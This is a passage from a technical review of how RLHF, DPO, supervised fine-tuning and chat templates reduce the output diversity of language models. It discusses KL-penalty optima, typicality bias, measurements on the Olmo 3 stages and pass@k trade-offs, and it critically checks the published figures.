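The formula multiplies each answer's advantage by that answer's probability, because the model learns from answers it samples and it samples common answers more often. In the earlier example, the two right answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.5, so both have an advantage of 0.5, but their terms in the formula are 0.225 and 0.025. Training therefore widens the gap between them, even though their rewards are equal.

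Sinha and colleagues call the resulting growth exponential, which overstates it in this example. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero, so the drift slows. They also write that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but it can't describe the full training with a penalty, because the penalty changes the gradient and exact optimization then leads to $\pi^*$. Elsewhere they claim, more defensibly, that the penalty opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. Their explanation is therefore most useful when the penalty is weak or absent.

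The paper's remedy divides each reward by the answer's frequency within the group of samples. In theory, this makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 53% and 47%. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO converged on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered them all. The correction reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

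Dividing each answer's reward by its frequency works only when answers can recur, such as the final number in a calculation. If a model writes eight different poems, each has a frequency of one in eight, so the correction divides all the rewards by the same number and doesn't encourage variety.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the KL penalty in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train two models against each other, one to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and the other to detect them. In an appendix, they argue that the penalty guarantees full support, meaning that every possible output keeps a probability above zero, "and thus prevents mode collapse".

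The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, so $\pi^*$ gives some probability to everything the reference model might write, but that probability can be far too small to matter. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of two answers that 80% and 20% of raters prefer. The standard reward model turns this into a reward difference of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are equally likely under the reference model, the log ratio of their probabilities under $\pi^*$ is 13.9. The majority's answer then has a probability of 99.9999%.

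Both answers still have nonzero probability, but the minority's answer would appear about once in a million samples. The entropy of the choice is about 0.00001 nats, compared with 0.50 for an 80/20 split. Checking that every answer has nonzero probability is also a poor test of collapse, because practically every language model passes it before sampling cutoffs are applied. The formula that turns scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, even in a model that always tells the same joke.

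### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the reward tends to favour text that is already likely, which they call typicality bias. They connect this bias to findings in psychology, including that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To model the bias, they split the reward into an answer's true quality and a bonus for how likely the reference model finds it:

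$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ measures the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Dividing by $\beta$ and taking the exponential turns the bonus into an extra power of the reference probability, so the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

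Among equally good answers, this is the reference distribution at a lower temperature, applied to whole texts. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so a probability ratio of 9 to 1 between two such answers under the reference model becomes 81 to 1, whereas unbiased raters would have left it at 9 to 1.

This also makes a fall in generated-text perplexity more likely, because raters with a typicality bias help to select the more predictable texts.

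Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then compared the helpfulness ratings with the answers' average log probability per token under two base models. The fitted $\lambda$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 for GLM 4.5, so the more predictable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings.

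However, when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may still be clearer, better organized or closer to what the user asked for, and those are good reasons to call it more helpful. So the fitted weight may partly reflect real differences in quality.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The formula uses the log probability of the whole text, but the measurements used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, then the exponent for a text of $n$ tokens is $1+\lambda/(n\beta)$. With $\lambda = 0.57$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the exponent is only 1.06, assuming the rewards are on the same scale as the fitted ratings. The bias would still favour predictable answers, but would sharpen the distribution of long texts much less than in the example with an exponent of 2.

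Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one, and a probability for each. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. With direct requests, models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas.

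Asking for probabilities may not be the important part of this kind of prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared such prompts with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. With either prompt, these models could produce many answers that people would rarely see by asking for one at a time.

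### Two parts of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues divide the KL penalty into a cross-entropy and an entropy, using the identity that also explains generated-text perplexity:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, divided by the number of tokens, is the log of the generated text's perplexity under the reference model. RLHF therefore gives the model a direct incentive to lower that perplexity and an equally weighted incentive to keep entropy high. If the model loses entropy by concentrating on likely answers, cross-entropy falls too, so the two changes nearly cancel and the penalty hardly grows. A researcher who later scores the text with the reference model will see only the improvement in perplexity.

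Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The same derivation as before gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the model in the earlier example would give the two answers 80% and 20% of the time, matching the raters.

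However, those settings do less to keep the output fluent. The reference probability has an exponent of only 0.1, so a text that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only four times less likely. The reward would have to rule out nearly all the nonsense by itself. Slocum and colleagues find that quality declines as $\alpha$ rises, and they get the best results between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality.

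Matching the raters' disagreement isn't always desirable either. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences used in one of the experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may have been random error. If so, amplifying the majority's choice removes some of the noise, as taking a vote would.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, because a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both the variety of the output and its closeness to the reference model. Removing the penalty would make the optimum even narrower. Raising $\beta$ restores variety, but it also reduces the influence of raters' preferences on the model.

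Researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with their own method, Soft Preference Learning, which has a version that skips reinforcement learning. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, both published DPO examples featured a Dr. Amelia and her father. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 changed the characters, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, Soft Preference Learning produced one story about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her younger sister, both mostly coherent.

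They compared the methods on every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning traded off quality and diversity better than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and better than every sampling method they tried in six of them. Ordinary temperature alters each token's probabilities separately, so one strange token can spoil the rest of a text. Soft Preference Learning acts like a temperature on whole texts, which keeps the most likely texts in the same order.

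### How much narrower do models become?

The formulas describe an ideal optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing in actual models with what they call the branching factor:

$$B = e^{H(\pi)/n}$$

$B$ is the self-perplexity. If all possible texts formed a tree with the same number of branches at every point, that number would be $B$.

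Researchers compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories and other tasks. They drew 50 answers to each prompt using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. They calculated the entropy at every step for short answers and estimated it for long ones from the log probability of the text, using a theorem by Mudireddy and colleagues.

The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the chat models. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, falling from about 12 to 1.2. These ratios compound over a text, so halving the branching factor reduces the effective number of 100-token answers by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

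The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, in both base and chat models. Chat models have so few plausible tokens to choose from that changing the sampling settings usually has little effect.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat model, which quickly lowered their branching factor too. They suggest that chat training mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text it already knew, by teaching it to begin with words like "Sure". This is consistent with the RLHF optimum, which only reweights what the reference model could already write. But the experiment can't show how much of the chat models' narrowing comes from preference training, because they also went through supervised fine-tuning.

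### An early dispute about the cause

Researchers were already arguing about the role of RLHF in 2022. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model, almost always answered "are bugs real?" by saying that there is no one answer to this question. The model often assigned its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

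Raising the temperature didn't make the model's answers about bugs more varied. They hardly changed at 1.4 and turned into gibberish at 1.9. When the researcher rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. It had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given the highest score. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later made this correction more visible. The corrected post still says that RLHF can cause collapse, citing a summarization model that used one template for almost every post it summarized, with the same spelling mistakes.

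Even without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on top-rated answers can make a model collapse onto what raters like, for much the same reason as RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training only on high-reward samples also moves a model towards a distribution concentrated on high rewards.

A reply on the forum LessWrong went further and questioned whether RLHF had any special effect. It compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The RLHF model didn't favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two, and on one prompt it was the lowest of the three.

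These results are good evidence against the claim that RLHF always lowers entropy. But they mostly concern the choice of a single number, which reveals little about longer answers. A model can have many possible words at each step and still end every story at a wedding, as one early OpenAI model did after it was trained to write positive text. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy on some tasks after RLHF, as the reply later acknowledged.

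Newer models show similar patterns. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities account for 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked to name a city.

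## Where in post-training is variety lost?

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with preference training, and often ends with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning can remove far more variety than preference training, which researchers at first blamed for the loss. The preference training objective does favour a few outputs, even when training works perfectly. How much variety each step removes depends on how much the earlier steps left.

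### The early case against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a model before and after RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

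After RLHF, summaries of the same post had much lower lexical and semantic diversity. A third measure, based on how often statements in two summaries contradict or imply each other, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though much less so. This smaller effect didn't come from the reward model alone, because using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model didn't produce it.

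GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF model's answers on both familiar and unfamiliar material. RLHF's advantage in handling unfamiliar material was clearest on instructions with several steps. Switching from Reddit posts to news articles reduced quality by about the same amount for RLHF and supervised fine-tuning.

The diversity result comes from experiments on summaries. Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

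They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which in theory should restore variety. In their runs it lowered both variety and quality, and they had no explanation. The formula for the best possible model is evidently a poor guide to the effect of raising the penalty in a real run.

The comparison began with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and left out the base model, so it couldn't show whether SFT had itself reduced variety. Later work sometimes read it as if it could. In a 2025 presentation, for example, Slocum and colleagues cited Kirk and colleagues for the claim that the loss of diversity "does not occur for SFT models".

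*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured diversity at each step of the pipeline in a controlled setup. It found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of finished outputs. Which step seems to reduce diversity more can therefore depend on which kind a researcher measures.

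On reasoning tasks, models may lose variety during supervised fine-tuning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that as fine-tuning made a model's first answer more accurate, its chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts fell quickly. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore that chance.

### Three routes from one base model

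These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so they couldn't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to do this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They studied 13 versions with seven billion parameters:

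- The base model.
- Three stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Three stages of Instruct, which answers directly. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
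- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The 15 test tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and most had about 500 prompts. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers deleted any reasoning before comparing the answers.

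The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct model was 38% below the base model after the same stage, then lost another 23 points during DPO and 5 during reinforcement learning. By another measure, 16 answers from the base model had as much variety as about 3.4 completely different answers, while 16 from either finished model had as much as about 1.8.

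DPO removed more than a third of the variety that Instruct still had, but only about a tenth of what Think still had, so someone who tested DPO alone could reach opposite conclusions from these two lines. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that once a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair are alike too, which leaves DPO little difference to learn from.

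The averages also mask some large swings. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little in other ways, which makes RL-Zero's 93% less impressive. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. A language model judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time.

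One exception was an RL-Zero model trained longer on code, which solved 66.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval. The base model solved either 1.6% or 18%, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right. The RL-Zero model's answers were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), and its correct programs differed in structure about as much as the base model's did. So reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making its answers more alike, at least on this task.

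Karouzos and colleagues also argue that narrower rewards reduce variety more. Rewards for following instructions preserved 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and rewards for code preserved 88%. Much of that gap comes from one task, predicting the output of short programs, where the instruction-following model was twice as varied as the base model. Without that task, the figures are about 93% and 88%.

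### Data or method?

Think and Instruct went through the same three steps with different data and lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data matters as well as method, and advise against taking training answers from only one or two models when variety is important.

Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from Think after Think's own supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Only 38% of the original variety was left at that point, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Instruct therefore had 38% less variety than the base model after this stage, but the stage itself restored some of the variety that had been lost by the end of Think's fine-tuning.

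This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning on the right data can widen a model that is already narrow. But it doesn't show what Instruct's data would have done to the base model directly. The recovery also wasn't universal. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more than Instruct at supervised fine-tuning on all 15 tasks, but their figures show Instruct losing more on two of them, IFEval (51% against 45%) and WildBench (61% against 52%).

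The comparison also can't show which feature of the data made the difference, because Instruct's examples came from more models, contained no reasoning, and included requests to call software functions. Schaffelder and Gatt tested the number of sources more cleanly by using answers from either one model or four. The four-model mixture helped preserve output variety, which supports Karouzos and colleagues' advice.

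The two finished models, however, kept almost the same amount of variety, 38% and 34%. The training data affected when variety was lost much more than how much remained at the end. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that only a different training objective would raise the final level. Alternatively, the two lines may have ended up close together because they shared so much, including the early Think model and the pool of DPO prompts.

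All 13 models are from one family and are the same size. Larger models may lose more variety, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that supervised fine-tuning reduces semantic diversity more as scale increases.

The measured losses also depend on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. With the recommended settings, the base model's average semantic diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the losses would look somewhat larger against that baseline. The researchers tested those settings only on the base model, so they don't show how much variety the finished models would regain at a higher temperature.

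### More varied words, fewer different answers

On the short-story prompts in WritingPrompts, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories used many more distinct words and phrases but were much more alike in meaning.

| Task | Lexical diversity: base | Think | Instruct | Semantic diversity: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
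| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Averaged over the 15 tasks, lexical diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both finished models, though it fell on five tasks. Semantic diversity fell on all 15.

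A likely reason is that the lexical measure counts repetition within each answer as well as between answers. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, which lowers their score even when the 16 stories have nothing in common. If post-training removes this repetition, the score rises even if the stories have become more alike. A researcher who checked a safety intervention with perplexity and a count of distinct words could therefore see both improve while the model's answers became more alike.

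The logical measure changed less. It is above 1 when answers contradict each other more than they imply each other, and on PRISM it fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers to contested questions therefore sounded alike but still contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects different views or just inconsistency.

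The judge preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But it compared stories two at a time, so it couldn't penalize repetition across stories.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers?

Some of the lost variety was not useful. For example, a model that gives five different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than one that always gets it right. To separate this loss from the loss of useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once among the correct answers only ($D_c$), using prompts with at least two correct answers.

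If $D_c$ falls nearly as much as $D_a$, the model has stopped giving some of its right answers, whereas a fall in $D_a$ alone means it has only stopped making varied mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the lost variety to narrowing among correct answers. They put the share at 57–64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on the short programs in MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval.

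They don't give an exact formula for these shares. The obvious one divides the first fall by the second:

$$\text{share from narrowing} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

Applied to their published averages for Instruct, it gives these results:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share by this formula | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
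| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | Below 10% |

The same calculation for Think gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The large discrepancy on MBPP might arise because the two averages for correct answers cover different problems. The base model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems, while a better model also solves harder ones. Restricting the calculation to problems both models solve could give a different share.

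On MBPP, program structure also appears to become much less varied after post-training. Pairs of correct programs differed in structure by an average of 0.93 in the base model, 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, asking it more than once also helps less. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by voting, which means taking the most common of 16 answers. Voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think was already at 93%, so it had little room to improve and gained only 0.4 points. A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model for mathematics and a version of Think without its reasoning both got 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained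 15 points from voting, while the Think version gained 7.

### Does the reasoning narrow the answers?

That version of Think came from an experiment to test whether writing out the reasoning itself made the answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, so the model had to answer straight away. They report that this did not restore variety on any of the tasks.

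For 12 of the 15 tasks, that is close to what their figures show. The largest gain on those tasks was on stories, from 0.199 to 0.245, and variety fell on four of them. On summaries, though, it rose considerably:

| Finished Think model | Base model's diversity | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
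| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. Since quality fell so much, some of the new variety probably came from bad summaries. Across all 15 tasks, removing the reasoning closed about an eighth of the gap between Think and the base model, but it also lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

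Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that changes to how the model is run can't repair it on their own. Their experiment supports the first claim fairly well, at least on tasks other than summarization. The second claim is too strong, because they changed only one thing about how the model is run.

### The chat template

Researchers can also change the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before a chat model reads it, including special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the template. The weights stayed the same, so any difference came from the prompt.

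For six of their nine tasks, they used 512 prompts and drew 10 answers to each at a temperature of 1. These are the semantic diversity scores on ROCStory, where the model completes a short everyday story:

| Model | With template | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
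| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template roughly doubled variety in three of the models. Across all nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The effect doesn't require preference training, since it appeared in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

Diversity stayed low even when Yun and colleagues replaced the template's markers with meaningless ones, and it was still well below the score for a bare instruction when they used plain labels for the user and the assistant. Telling a three-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative raised its diversity on ROCStory only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 when they removed the template. The template also lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the first 50 tokens of an answer, so self-perplexity would be lower with the template than without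 it.

Chat models therefore keep some variety that their usual prompts don't bring out. Asking for several answers at once, as Zhang and colleagues did, also recovers some of it. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test their finished models without a chat template, so part of the loss they measured might disappear with a plainer prompt. It is unclear how much, because Yun and colleagues didn't compare the variety of their chat models with that of the base models.

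Removing the template can lower accuracy. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model using a standard template, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval, stayed the same on MMLU, and rose from 16% to 30% on HumanEval.

They also fine-tuned a copy on the same data without a template, so that training and use matched. This copy scored 44% on GSM8K and 31% on IFEval, but only 13% on HumanEval. Its diversity on WritingPrompts was 0.53, close to the first model's 0.55 without its template and well above its 0.42 with one. On ROCStory, the copy's diversity was only 0.40, compared with the first model's 0.47 without the template and 0.36 with it. Most of the extra variety on ROCStory therefore seems to have come from prompting the first model in a format it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, which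 may have made it behave more like the base model.

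## Is less variety a loss of capability?

A model can lose variety without losing capability if the missing answers were bad or nobody needed more than one. But it does lose capability if one of the missing answers was its only way of solving a hard problem. To tell which has happened, we need to know the task and how many answers people sample from the model.

### Counting only the usable answers

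Most people who ask a chatbot a question want one good answer and never see the others it might have given. A base model's varied answers also include many mistakes, and mistakes made up most of the variety that Olmo 3 lost on the programming test HumanEval.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that are good enough to use. They define effective semantic diversity as

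$$D = \frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs drawn}}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and those 8 all do different things. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. A preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 run, but those 24 do only 12 different things, so it scores 12/32, or 0.375. The tuned model repeats itself more, but it still gives the user more distinct working programs to choose from.

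For their comparisons, they used a version that averages over pairs of outputs. A pair scores 0 if both programs fail or both do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, so a working program paired with a failed one scores 1. A model whose working programs were all identical would therefore score about 0.5 if half its programs failed, and 0 if none did.

The 108 programming prompts specified only the input format, leaving the program's task open. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity, and each pair's score was the product of the two stories' quality ratings and their dissimilarity.

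The table compares preference-tuned Llama models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. The figures are effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation), and 0.8 is usually considered large.

| Effect of preference tuning | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | +1.48 |
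| Model-judged diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

Preference tuning increased effective diversity on both tasks, although the wording of programs became less varied. Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among the programs that ran, so the gain came from producing more working programs. Most of the gain was due to reinforcement learning. DPO alone made no significant difference on the programming task.

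The result for stories depends heavily on how the formula weighs quality against variety. If quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while dissimilarity halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the score still rises, from 0.15 to 0.19. Someone who wanted ten different plots might not find the second model more useful.

### Which requests call for variety

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds, according to what a user would want to differ between answers:

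| Kind of request | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Many right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
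| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements, such as tone or structure |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

Jain and colleagues drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. On questions with one right answer, raising the temperature or asking generally for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Their own prompts have the model classify the request first, then give the kind of variety that suits it. With these prompts, the three commercial models kept to one answer on such questions. On mathematics problems, general requests for diversity did not produce different methods, while the tailored prompts produced two or three.

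Judges who scored the answers against a checklist written for each prompt found almost no drop in quality. The drop was more noticeable in the two smaller open models, which classified only about half the requests correctly, compared with about 85% for the commercial models.

A model that has become more consistent about facts has improved, even though it would score lower on a diversity test that treats every prompt alike. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The detoxified models that lost variety also lost accuracy on MMLU, where each question has one right answer.

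### Several attempts at one problem

When a program can check the answers, as software tests do for code, it makes sense to draw a hundred answers and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, averaged over all the problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose model A solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3. Its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@16 is $1-0.7^{16}$, or 0.997. Model B always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 0.60. B is twice as good for someone who asks once, but A is better for anyone who can make three or more attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes reinforcement learning as pushing models towards B's pattern, with some problems approaching certain success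 while others become harder to solve. (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this to explain the results below.)

In practice, researchers draw $n \ge k$ answers to each problem and count the $c$ correct ones. They then compute the chance that $k$ of these answers, chosen at random, include at least one correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them on mathematics, code and visual problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.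 In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Repeated guessing can produce a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model did so for 23.

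They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still trailed the base model, so lower entropy explains only some of the missing solutions. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

They also used perplexity as evidence. The base model gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, so they concluded that it might already write those solutions itself. This evidence came from two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. An average over tokens can also hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single token that the base model would pick once in a million times, that token raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

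### Later evidence on pass@k

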